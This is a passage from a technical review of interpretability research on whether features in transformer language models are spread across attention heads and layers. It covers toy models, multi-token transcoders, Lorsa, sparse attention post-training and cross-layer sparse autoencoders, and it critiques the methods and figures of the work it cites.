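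I think the objection refutes the claim that scarcity forces the division, but it doesn't show that the division is absent. In both toy tasks, trained heads shared behaviours, and each head took part in several of them. Whatever the reason for the sharing, a researcher who inspects one head at a time can draw the wrong conclusions.

Some tasks need several heads, at least under restrictions. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) shows that a representation serving several tasks at once can need more heads, even when each task is easy for one head followed by a linear classifier. It also cites an earlier observation that a single head followed by a linear classifier cannot compute the XOR of two bits. But if a neural network processes the head's output instead, one head can approximate almost any function, given enough dimensions or numerical precision. In a real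 transformer an MLP follows the heads, so whether a task needs several heads depends on how much information each one can carry.

### Five attention features in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that has more behaviours than heads by construction. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five "true" attention features, each with its own attention pattern and its own random OV matrix. Both were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. For each sample they:

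1. filled a residual stream of several tokens with random numbers and drew a random attention pattern for each feature;
2. applied all five features to the stream, added the results and applied a ReLU, which gave the target;
3. gave a smaller model the five patterns and had it combine them into just two heads through a learned mixing matrix. The same matrix combined the five OV matrices into two;
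4. applied these two heads and a ReLU, and trained the mixing matrix to reduce the squared error against the target.

The algebra shows what the mixing matrix has to achieve. Let $A_i$ and $M_i$ be the pattern and OV matrix of feature $i$, and let $m_i$ be the two numbers that determine how much of feature $i$ goes into each head. Before the ReLU, the two heads together add to position $t$

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} (m_i \cdot m_k) \sum_s A_{i,ts}\, M_k\, h_s .$$

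The terms with $i = k$ are the ones in the target, and they have the right size if each $m_i$ has length 1. The other terms are interference, because each combines one feature's attention pattern with another feature's OV matrix. Such a term disappears only if $m_i$ and $m_k$ are perpendicular, and at most two directions in a plane can be mutually perpendicular. If the five vectors formed a regular pentagon, for instance, each would have a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

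When the researchers plotted the five learned vectors, the arrangement strongly resembled the regular shapes from earlier toy models of feature superposition. They saw this arrangement when the OV matrices were sparse, but tended not to see superposition when the matrices were dense.

The paper doesn't explain this, but a plausible reason is that sparse OV matrices let the ReLU remove negative interference. If only one term contributes to an output number and that term is negative interference, the ReLU correctly sets the number to zero. With dense OV matrices, many terms add up in every output number, and the ReLU can't separate them.

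This model partly addresses the objection, because a hidden two-head algorithm is unlikely when the five features are independent and random. But it is also less like a transformer. It is given its attention patterns instead of computing them with a QK circuit, and its mixing matrix can subtract one pattern from another, whereas softmax never produces negative attention. The experiment therefore shows that compressing features into fewer heads can be beneficial, but not that ordinary training would produce this solution.

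### Separating shared behaviours with gates

If heads share behaviours, a researcher might try to replace the layer with a wider one whose heads don't. Mathwin and colleagues built such a replacement, the gated attention block, for skip-trigrams with a shared first token. It has twice as many heads as the original, and each head has a gate for every pair of tokens, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention from one token to the other.

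Training makes the new block reproduce the original's outputs and penalises it for opening several gates on the same pair of tokens. For gates $g_1, g_2, \dots$ on one pair, the penalty is

$$\Big(\sum_r g_r^{\,0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}.$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.6 for two half-open gates, so using a single head gives a lower penalty. The researchers also fixed the size of the value and output weights so that larger weights could not compensate for nearly closed gates.

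They tested this on a model with four heads and five skip-trigrams. In the original model, four skip-trigrams each relied on a single head and one was spread over all four heads. In the gated block with eight heads, each skip-trigram relied on a single head, and the prediction stayed correct when any or all of the other heads were removed. The method also worked on their other trained toy models and on models with hand-set weights.

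As the algebra at the start of this section shows, many divisions among heads produce the same outputs, and the penalty selects one of them. The result therefore shows only that an equivalent block with cleanly separated features exists. The original may work differently, and Mathwin and colleagues didn't study closely whether the internal behaviour matches. They also didn't compare the gated block with an ordinary block of eight heads, so the extra heads alone may account for some of the separation.

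The penalty only applies to heads that attend between the same two tokens, so it can't separate Greenspan and Wynroe's heads, which attend to different source tokens. It also doesn't apply across layers. A commenter pointed out that it can fail even within one layer. Suppose three jobs each need two heads' worth of dimensions, and heads 1 and 2 do the first job, heads 2 and 3 do the second, and heads 3 and 1 do the third. Six heads could give each job its own pair, but two gates are open for each job either way, so the penalty doesn't favour the separated version.

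### Independent computations in shared heads

In all these toy models, part of the dispute is over what the right units are. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids that question by using data for which theory specifies the computation in advance. It trains transformers on factored sequence processes, in which several hidden processes jointly produce each token. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each process, or factor.

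Transformers tend to store such estimates separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that in a transformer trained on data from five linked processes, the subspaces for different factors became orthogonal during training. One might expect each factor to have its own set of heads too.

The ICML study finds that this need not happen. The required update for each factor constrains only the sum of what all heads write into that factor's subspace. Consider an invented example with two factors, weather and traffic. The weather estimate should draw 0.8 of its update from the latest token and 0.2 from the one before, while traffic should draw 0.5 from each. Two very different pairs of heads can do this:

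| Solution | Attention to latest and previous token | Strength of writing to weather | Strength of writing to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, head 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate, head 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared, head 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shared, head 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the shared solution, neither head has the attention pattern of either factor, and both heads write to both factors. But if we multiply each head's attention by how strongly it writes to weather and add the results, we get 0.8 and 0.2 again. The study introduces a measure of this kind, effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a subspace. It recovers the predicted computation even when the individual attention maps look meaningless.

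In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some contributed to several factors. Which of these occurs depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the eigenvalues of the transition matrix of the process that generates the data. *Constrained Belief Updates* (2025) had already linked these eigenvalues to what attention heads do.

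An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that an observation's influence halves with every step, which one head can imitate by attending less to older tokens. With an eigenvalue of −0.5, the influence also changes sign at every step (1, −0.5, 0.25, and so on). A single head with a fixed OV matrix can't reproduce this, because its attention weights are never negative. It takes a second head, so that one can attend to tokens an even number of steps back while the other attends to the rest and writes with the opposite sign.

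In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) mathematically analysed a simplified model of attention. Its heads start training unspecialised, then align with different directions in the data one after another. How far heads share a feature may therefore depend partly on when training stops.

A researcher can thus safely analyze a head on its own only after checking that other heads don't add to or cancel what it writes. Analyzing the sum over heads is safer, but it requires knowing which subspace to look at, and that subspace is given for the factored processes but not for a language model. Some indirect evidence suggests that language models can also divide a feature among heads in different but equivalent ways. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random starts and finds that heads vary considerably,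 most in the middle layers, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. Weight decay made the heads more consistent, as one would expect if it helps select among equivalent divisions.

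## How far are features spread over heads in trained language models?

In a toy model, researchers can build in the true features and check which heads produce them. In a trained language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate the features and their spread together. They also have to distinguish a polysemantic head, which does several unrelated jobs, from a divided feature, which several heads produce jointly, though the two are often confused.

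Attention superposition requires both that heads are polysemantic and that features are divided among heads, and either can occur without the other. If one head completes years and also matches newlines, and no other head does either, the head is polysemantic but neither job is divided. If two heads each supply half of the France feature and do nothing else, the feature is divided but neither head is polysemantic.

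### A dictionary that can mix heads

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team tested for features spread over several attention heads, using a new kind of sparse dictionary called the multi-token transcoder. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the design in *Progress on Attention* and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

An SAE rewrites the vector of one token at a time. A multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream for a whole text as it enters a layer, and predicts what the layer's attention block will add. (It can also predict the stream after the whole layer, MLP included.) Each latent $i$ works in three steps:

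1. An encoder reads every token $s$ separately and gives the latent a strength $f_{i,s}$ there, much as in an SAE.
2. A list of numbers $\lambda_{i,r}$, one for each head $r$ of the original layer, mixes the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for this latent. The latent's strength moves along that pattern to the later token $t$:

$$z_{i,t} = \sum_s \Big(\sum_r \lambda_{i,r} A^r_{t,s}\Big) f_{i,s} .$$

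3. A decoder adds the vector $z_{i,t}\, d_i$ at token $t$.

Suppose a France latent has strength 2 at "Lyon". Head 1 attends from the last word of the text to "Lyon" with weight 0.6, and head 2 does so with weight 0.3. If the latent's mixing numbers for these heads are 1 and 0.5, its attention to "Lyon" is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, so its strength at the last word is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer transformer. Many latents had attention patterns that people could interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Latents for induction relied mostly on heads already known as induction heads, and several of these latents often had nearly the same mixing numbers.

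To test whether mixing heads matters, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version that limited each latent to one head. At equal MSE, it usually needed two to four times as many active latents (L0). Its latents were also harder to interpret, because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers call these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

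The caution is justified because L0 counts latents in a description, not mechanisms in the model. Divided features raise the L0 of the one-head version. If three heads write France with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one mixed latent can describe this, while the one-head version needs three latents for the same accuracy. But the same gap can arise in other ways, because a more flexible dictionary usually compresses better whether or not its flexibility corresponds to anything in the model. Two heads may each do a complete job and overlap on some texts, and one mixed latent can cover the overlap. A mixture can also subtract one head's pattern from another's. Some latents attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before, which no single softmax head can do.

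The team also compared the one-head transcoder with latents that were trained only to reconstruct the stream, like those of an SAE, and then moved through a single head. Those latents were much harder to interpret. They compressed slightly better when very few were active, and otherwise about as well or substantially worse. This suggests that what the model moves depends on where it moves it, so an SAE that processes only one token at a time may find the wrong units for attention.

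Even with the right kind of dictionary, it is hard to say what counts as one attention feature. Each latent moves a single direction, so a behaviour that copies many directions along one pattern should appear as a cluster of latents with similar mixing numbers. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, although the researchers had expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. A statement like "half of all attention features are divided" therefore depends on how the researcher groups latents into features.

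### Do heads in different layers share features?

A multi-token transcoder covers one layer. To look across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on value vectors. The value vector of head $r$ at token $s$ is $W_V^r h_s$, the information the head would pass on if a later token attended to $s$. They concatenated the value vectors of all heads in a layer and trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads.

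The joint SAE did better than the two separate ones over a wide range of settings. At a fixed error, it had roughly half the combined L0 of the separate SAEs. At a fixed L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention represents features across layers.

But the L0 would also halve if features simply persisted in the residual stream. Suppose layer 2 writes France at "Lyon", no later layer changes it, and heads in layers 4 and 10 both read the residual stream there. Both heads then have France in their value vectors. The separate SAEs use one latent each for it and the joint SAE uses one in total, even though the two layers computed nothing together. Value vectors also leave out the attention patterns, so the SAE's latents don't show whether the two layers send France to the same place. The result shows that heads in distant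 layers read much of the same information, but not that they jointly produce a feature.

The way the researchers combined the errors of the separate SAEs may also be a problem. They added the errors and divided by $\sqrt 2$. If the normalised error is the squared error as a fraction of the variance, two SAEs with an error of 0.20 each would get a combined error of 0.28, although their average is 0.20. In that case, the formula makes the separate SAEs look worse than they are.

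The outputs that heads add to the residual stream are better evidence of how far features are spread over heads than the inputs they read from it. The team also tried combining a cross-layer dictionary for attention outputs with one for MLPs, which improved the trade-off between MSE and L0 "somewhat".

### Tracing latents back to heads

Another way to measure spread is to train a dictionary on a whole attention layer and then check which heads each latent draws on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for every layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They took what each head had gathered from the text, before its output weights $W_O$ turn it into a residual-stream vector, and joined the 12 results into one long vector. An SAE trained on this vector has latents whose directions consist of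 12 slices, one per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert} .$$

For example, slices of length 3 and 1 give shares of 75 and 25 percent. These shares are only a proxy for what each head writes to the residual stream, because they ignore $W_O$. A head with a long slice may still write little, and two long slices may cancel after $W_O$.

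The SAEs activated 3 to 21 latents per token. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions in one layer at a time preserved 76 to 99 percent of that layer's contribution to predicting text. About 80 percent of the sampled latents were interpretable.

Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten latents with the largest share in each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that at least 90 percent of the heads are polysemantic. They say "at least" because a head whose top ten latents are related may still have another function. The true figure could also be lower, since a person may miss an abstract pattern that connects ten latents.

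They checked one head without SAEs. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to help complete web addresses. On test texts for each task, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. This confirms that the head does both tasks, but it does not show how much other heads contribute to either.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, measured more directly how features are divided among heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces an attention layer with thousands of very narrow heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each head reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each token. Lorsa learns its own QK weights instead of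 mixing the original attention patterns, but groups of 64 or 128 heads share each set of QK weights to save parameters.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

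Lorsa separates behaviours finely. In Pythia, it has different heads for induction on last names, abbreviations and the word "you". In Llama, for the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

In automated tests of interpretability, Lorsa did better than attention SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the rest. Most heads in the dictionary stayed inactive, and in one set of runs about 11 percent of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained. Fixing the QK weights to the original ones raised the unexplained share to 12.4 percent, so the learned attention patterns aren't just copies of the original heads' patterns.

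To measure spread in Pythia, He and colleagues split the output of each Lorsa head into contributions from the original heads and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that about 25 percent of Lorsa heads are spread over multiple heads, which matches these counts only if "multiple" means three or more. The counts also depend on the cutoff, since a Lorsa head that gets 89 percent of its output from one original head is counted as spread over more than one.

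The Lorsa head for "you" shows how hard such a count is to interpret. It draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia, both of which are induction heads. The two heads could be jointly performing one function, or each could be performing a complete function that overlaps with the other's.

Kissane and colleagues found overlap of this sort in GPT-2 Small. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both perform induction and look redundant, but the latents with the largest share in head 5.1 respond mainly to repeated sequences of at least two tokens. To test this, the researchers measured how much each head attends to the token that induction would copy. In random text, when only a single token was repeated, the average was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for head 5.5. With longer repetitions, the average for head 5.1 rose above 0.7. In real text, they shortened long repetitions to one token by replacing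 the token before it. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 was still 0.43. If a dictionary had one latent for "'you' comes next by induction", that latent would therefore be spread over both heads on a long repetition, even though each head has an understandable role of its own.

### How much can a single head explain?

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what an attention head does across a broad sample of text, and uses it on heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Earlier work had found a head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, this head also connects the parts of split years and long words. The tokenizer splits years like 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. In long words, it connects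 parts such as "interpret" and "ability".

The three jobs accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at. They also formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that the head itself processes them differently. Even so, a description of a job can be incomplete. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit their earlier analysis had not predicted.

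This head is clearly polysemantic, but that doesn't imply superposition. An MLP neuron always writes the same direction, so if it responds to both years and newlines, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write many directions, so if it writes $(1, 0)$ for a year and $(0, 1)$ for a newline, later layers can distinguish them from this head alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether other heads also contribute to the three jobs. Because a head can be polysemantic without superposition, the estimate that 90 percent of GPT-2 Small's heads are polysemantic is little evidence of how many features are divided among heads.

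Some heads that look polysemantic may follow a single rule. Researchers studied another Haiku head because it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Its strongest examples on ordinary text included sentiment classification and dialogues but no multiple-choice questions, and each example involved a different set of features. Yet in each case the head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant, and to copy it when the model was about to produce such content. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head follows a single rule, though they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet state the rule precisely enough to test it.

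A third case shows how a head can look incoherent because of what another head has written into its input. This head seemed to attend between places and people without any clear rule. In sentences that wrongly included one foreign city in a list of five cities in a country, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 percent of the time. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The researchers could explain this connection by following features from one head to another, without assuming that several heads jointly produce those features.

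Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features are spread over several heads, but write that there is no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together. Two overlapping induction heads don't meet this standard. The standard is stricter than what the L0 comparison or the Lorsa counts measure, so the same research team could report growing confidence in attention superposition in 2025 and still have no worked example in May 2026.

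They also point out that in attention SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each latent can write in only one direction, so the dictionary has to split a broad behaviour such as copying into many latents. The proportion of Lorsa heads that draw on several original heads may therefore differ a lot from the proportion of behaviours that do.

There is also some evidence that heads are reasonable units on the reading side. A head's QK matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, in which the score between tokens $t$ and $s$ becomes

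$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, (h_t \cdot u_k)\,(v_k \cdot h_s) .$$

The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular vectors of the matrix. The $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular, as are the $v_k$, and each $\sigma_k$ weights one part. Each part compares one direction at the attending token with one direction at the source. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined whether these directions match the features the head responds to.

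In a toy model trained to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, a head was trained to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the attending token and another at the source. After training, these two features lined up with one pair of singular vectors. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such feature pairs, all 20 lined up. A single pair provably aligns exactly if the features point evenly in all directions, and approximately if they overlap little.

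The features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They looked at heads in Pythia-160M that help with a standard test, in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Typically, one to four of the 64 terms were enough. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the weights $\sigma_k$, a few terms were no longer enough, so the result isn't simply due to a few large $\sigma_k$.

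This suggests that a head often responds to only a few things in a given pair of tokens, and that a researcher may find them by studying that head alone. Several heads can still respond to the same things. Two of the same researchers had earlier found nearly identical singular vectors in several heads, but they left open whether the heads use them in a coordinated way.

### How much spreading does a model need?

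Measuring which heads take part in a behaviour requires interventions, which have their own complications. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They calculated how much of the effect of a feature at one token on a feature at another passes through each head. Several heads in the same layer can carry one such link.

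They then selected the heads that contributed most and removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from what those heads' QK circuits read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This took intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads. Later heads probably compensate when earlier ones stop attending, so a count of the heads that have to be disabled can include backups that weren't doing the job before.

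In another experiment, researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended when the colour fitted the object, and others when it didn't. The researchers could reverse the answer by scaling up the output of one such head, and scaling up several had a stronger effect. This is consistent with several heads making overlapping checks, but it doesn't show that one head normally decides the answer, because the researchers amplified the head beyond its normal output.

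A more direct way to find out how much of this spread a model needs is to train it to use less attention. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds an open-or-closed gate to every possible connection between two tokens in each head of existing models. It then trains the models further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the loss below a fixed limit.

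| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The increase in loss means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 percent in GPT-2 and 5 percent in OLMo. The researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, so 0.22 percent of the connections is fewer than ten per head in a whole text.

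These percentages overstate how much useful computation the training removed. Softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so an ordinary head has 100 percent of its connections by definition, even if most carry almost nothing. Its weights also have to sum to one, so it has to attend to some tokens even when none are useful, while a gated head can attend to none.

The number of heads needed for a task is more informative. When the task was to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, it took 61 of the original GPT-2's 144 heads to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer, but only 9 heads in the sparse version. On other tasks, the original models used 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the direct influence of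 the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

So GPT-2 can copy a letter, and predict text almost as well as before, with far less sharing among heads than ordinary training produced. This counts against the idea that the model spreads such behaviours across heads because it has too few of them. But Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights over 1.2 million steps, so its MLPs may have taken over some of what the heads did, and the original model could still rely on features divided among heads. Nine heads may not be the minimum either, since the training penalised open connections and not the number of heads in use.

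The counts above come from ranking heads by their importance for each prompt separately. When the researchers instead ranked heads by average importance over many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on only one task, predicting a year later than a given one. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different years. If so, a behaviour can depend on few heads for any one prompt and still be spread over many heads across the whole task.

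## Does the same direction keep its meaning from layer to layer?

If later layers mostly don't change a feature after a block writes it, a direction that means "France" at layer 8 should still mean "France" at layer 20. Some researchers test this by training one dictionary on all layers and checking where each of its directions is active. Others train a separate dictionary for each layer, then match their latents across layers.

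### One dictionary for all layers of BERT

The first approach goes back to Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with first pointing out how features differ between layers. They studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. They pooled the vectors from all layers and learned one set of directions, requiring each vector to be a sparse sum of those directions with no negative strengths. An optimiser worked out the strengths separately for each vector, where an SAE would use an encoder.

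Yun and colleagues scored each direction's importance in each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest strengths there. The scores changed smoothly with depth. Some peaked early and declined slowly, while others rose over several layers and peaked late. Yun and colleagues concluded that the model carries early features through to the last layer, but with less and less weight because other features keep joining them.

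One direction ends up representing "left" as a verb. At layer 0, its strongest examples also include "left hand" and "left wing". At layer 2, most of them use "left" as a verb, and by layer 4 all of them do. The direction's strength at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

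For other directions, Yun and colleagues described the pattern they saw at layer 8 and counted how many of the top 200 examples fitted it at other depths:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institutions followed by an abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Measurements with a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

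The direction for African names keeps its meaning across layers, but the one for conversions responds to other text with brackets and numbers at layers 4 and 6. Yun and colleagues interpret this as a pattern that develops gradually, and later layers may well build the conversion feature from this early activity. But a dictionary with a limited number of directions could also use the same one for two unrelated features at different depths.

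The smooth curves are weaker evidence of persistence than they look. The 1,000 largest strengths in layer 3 can come from different tokens than those in layer 9, so a direction could have a smooth curve without ever being active in both layers on the same token.

### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) looked at single tokens in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained one SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. The SAE therefore uses the same directions at every layer, but different latents can activate at each one. It keeps the 32 largest latent activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

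Most of their models are Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They also used GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the main experiments, the SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the stream, or 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia. On the Pythia models, the SAE left 8 to 11 percent of the variance unexplained. Where the researchers also trained a separate SAE for each layer, the shared SAE did about as well.

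"Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs" reports that most latents were active in several layers over 10 million tokens, but in only one layer on a single prompt. The single-prompt result was unexpected. The vectors in adjacent layers are similar, and more so in larger models, so a latent was expected to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the token's path through the model.

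To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated a latent's activity on one token as a distribution over layers. If latent $j$ has strength $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, then layer $\ell$ gets the share

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})} .$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active in only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers. Suppose a latent is equally active in layers 3 and 4 on one token, and in layers 9 and 10 on another. The variance is 0.25 on each token but 9.25 for both tokens together, so the variance on a single token is 2.7 percent of the latent's overall variance. This percentage would be 100 for a latent that switched on at layer 3 on every token and stayed on at constant strength.

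The measured averages were between about 1 and 10 percent. Lawson and colleagues summarise this as a difference of about two orders of magnitude, although 10 percent is only a factor of ten. A latent's overall variance was 54 to 88 percent of the variance of all latents pooled, so most latents don't belong to a particular depth.

Because variance squares distances, the ratio can be small even when some latents stay active across several layers. Activity spread evenly over 24 layers has a variance of about 48. Activity spread evenly over six adjacent layers has a variance of about 3, which is 6 percent of that and well within the measured range. The average could therefore combine many latents that are active in one layer with a smaller number that are active in several.

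The figure, which ranged from 54 to 88 percent, generally increased with model size. A second measure, based on entropy, also rose slightly. A third, the proportion of layers in which a latent is active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, did not rise. Adding latents increases the first measure and decreases the other two. All three pool data from many tokens, so even a clear trend wouldn't show that features stay active across more layers on any one token in larger models.

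### Does this count against persistence?

Latents could be short-lived because features vanish quickly or because their directions drift from layer to layer. If layer 10 rotates the direction for France by 60 degrees, an SAE with fixed directions has to use a different latent for France in later layers, even if the model has lost no information.

Lawson and colleagues tested for drift with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. They applied the map before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder, expecting this to make latents active in more layers. On single tokens, latents did spread somewhat more, which would fit with drift explaining part of the result. But pooled over tokens they spread less, and the 54 to 88 percent figure fell to around 40 percent. The researchers considered the overall picture unchanged.

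The tuned lens is a limited correction. Its maps are trained to predict the model's final output from each layer's vector, not to align features across layers. Each layer uses the same linear map (plus a constant) for all features and texts, so the lens can't undo a rotation that depends on the context.

They also checked whether the SAE had learned separate copies of the same feature for different layers. If it had, many pairs of latents would have similar directions. They compared the real dictionaries with artificial ones made of noisy copies, in which pairs from the same original had a cosine similarity of around 0.5. The real dictionaries had few such pairs, so many slightly rotated copies are unlikely, but the test would not have detected a feature that turned by 90 degrees.

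The limit of 32 latents per vector can also turn a latent off while its feature is still present. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, and the researchers rescaled them before encoding. Suppose France has strength 2 and no layer ever changes it. If the stream vector has length 20 at layer 8 and length 80 at layer 20, France makes up a tenth of it at layer 8 and a fortieth at layer 20. By then 32 other features may be stronger, so the France latent would be off. The declining weights that Yun and colleagues reported are consistent with this explanation.

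The multi-layer SAE is therefore good evidence that a fixed direction rarely stays among the strongest at every layer. A dictionary that lets a feature's direction change between layers, such as a crosscoder, is better suited to testing whether the information itself persists.

### How to match latents from separate dictionaries

Matching latents after training avoids the requirement that directions stay fixed, at least in principle. The two usual criteria are how similar the latents' decoder directions are and how often they are active together, and they can disagree. Consider a France latent at layer 8 that is active on 100 tokens, and two candidates for its successor at layer 9 (the numbers are invented):

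| | Candidate A: European countries | Candidate B: France |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the layer-8 latent | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tokens on which it is active | 450 | 100 |
| Tokens on which both are active | 90 | 95 |
| Jaccard similarity (both active / at least one active) | 90/460 = 0.20 | 95/105 = 0.90 |
| Sufficiency (how often it is active when the layer-8 latent is) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Necessity (how often the layer-8 latent is active when it is) | 0.20 | 0.95 |

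Decoder similarity selects A and co-activation selects B. If layer 9 rotated the France feature's direction, B is the correct match. But B could also be a different feature that is active on the same tokens, such as one for French place names. Decoder similarity takes little compute because it requires no text, but it can't match a feature across a large rotation. Co-activation can, but it requires a lot of text, especially for rare latents.

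### Adjacent layers in GPT-2 Small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used co-activation to link latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. They ran 12 SAEs, one per layer with 24,576 latents each, on 10 million tokens. Besides the three measures in the table, they calculated the correlation between two latents' activation strengths.

A latent counts as "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. For example, a latent for panic and anxiety at layer 0 continues through a chain of similar latents up to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no such match in the next layer, or none in the previous layer, and the proportion rose to 80 percent in later layers.

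The threshold is strict, so a pair with a correlation of 0.9 counts as one feature disappearing and another appearing. A feature might also still be present in the next layer but missing from its dictionary. To check this, Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features' old directions in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE fails to reconstruct. They found no sign of those directions and suggest that such features split or merge with others. But the check wouldn't find a feature that the next layer had rotated.

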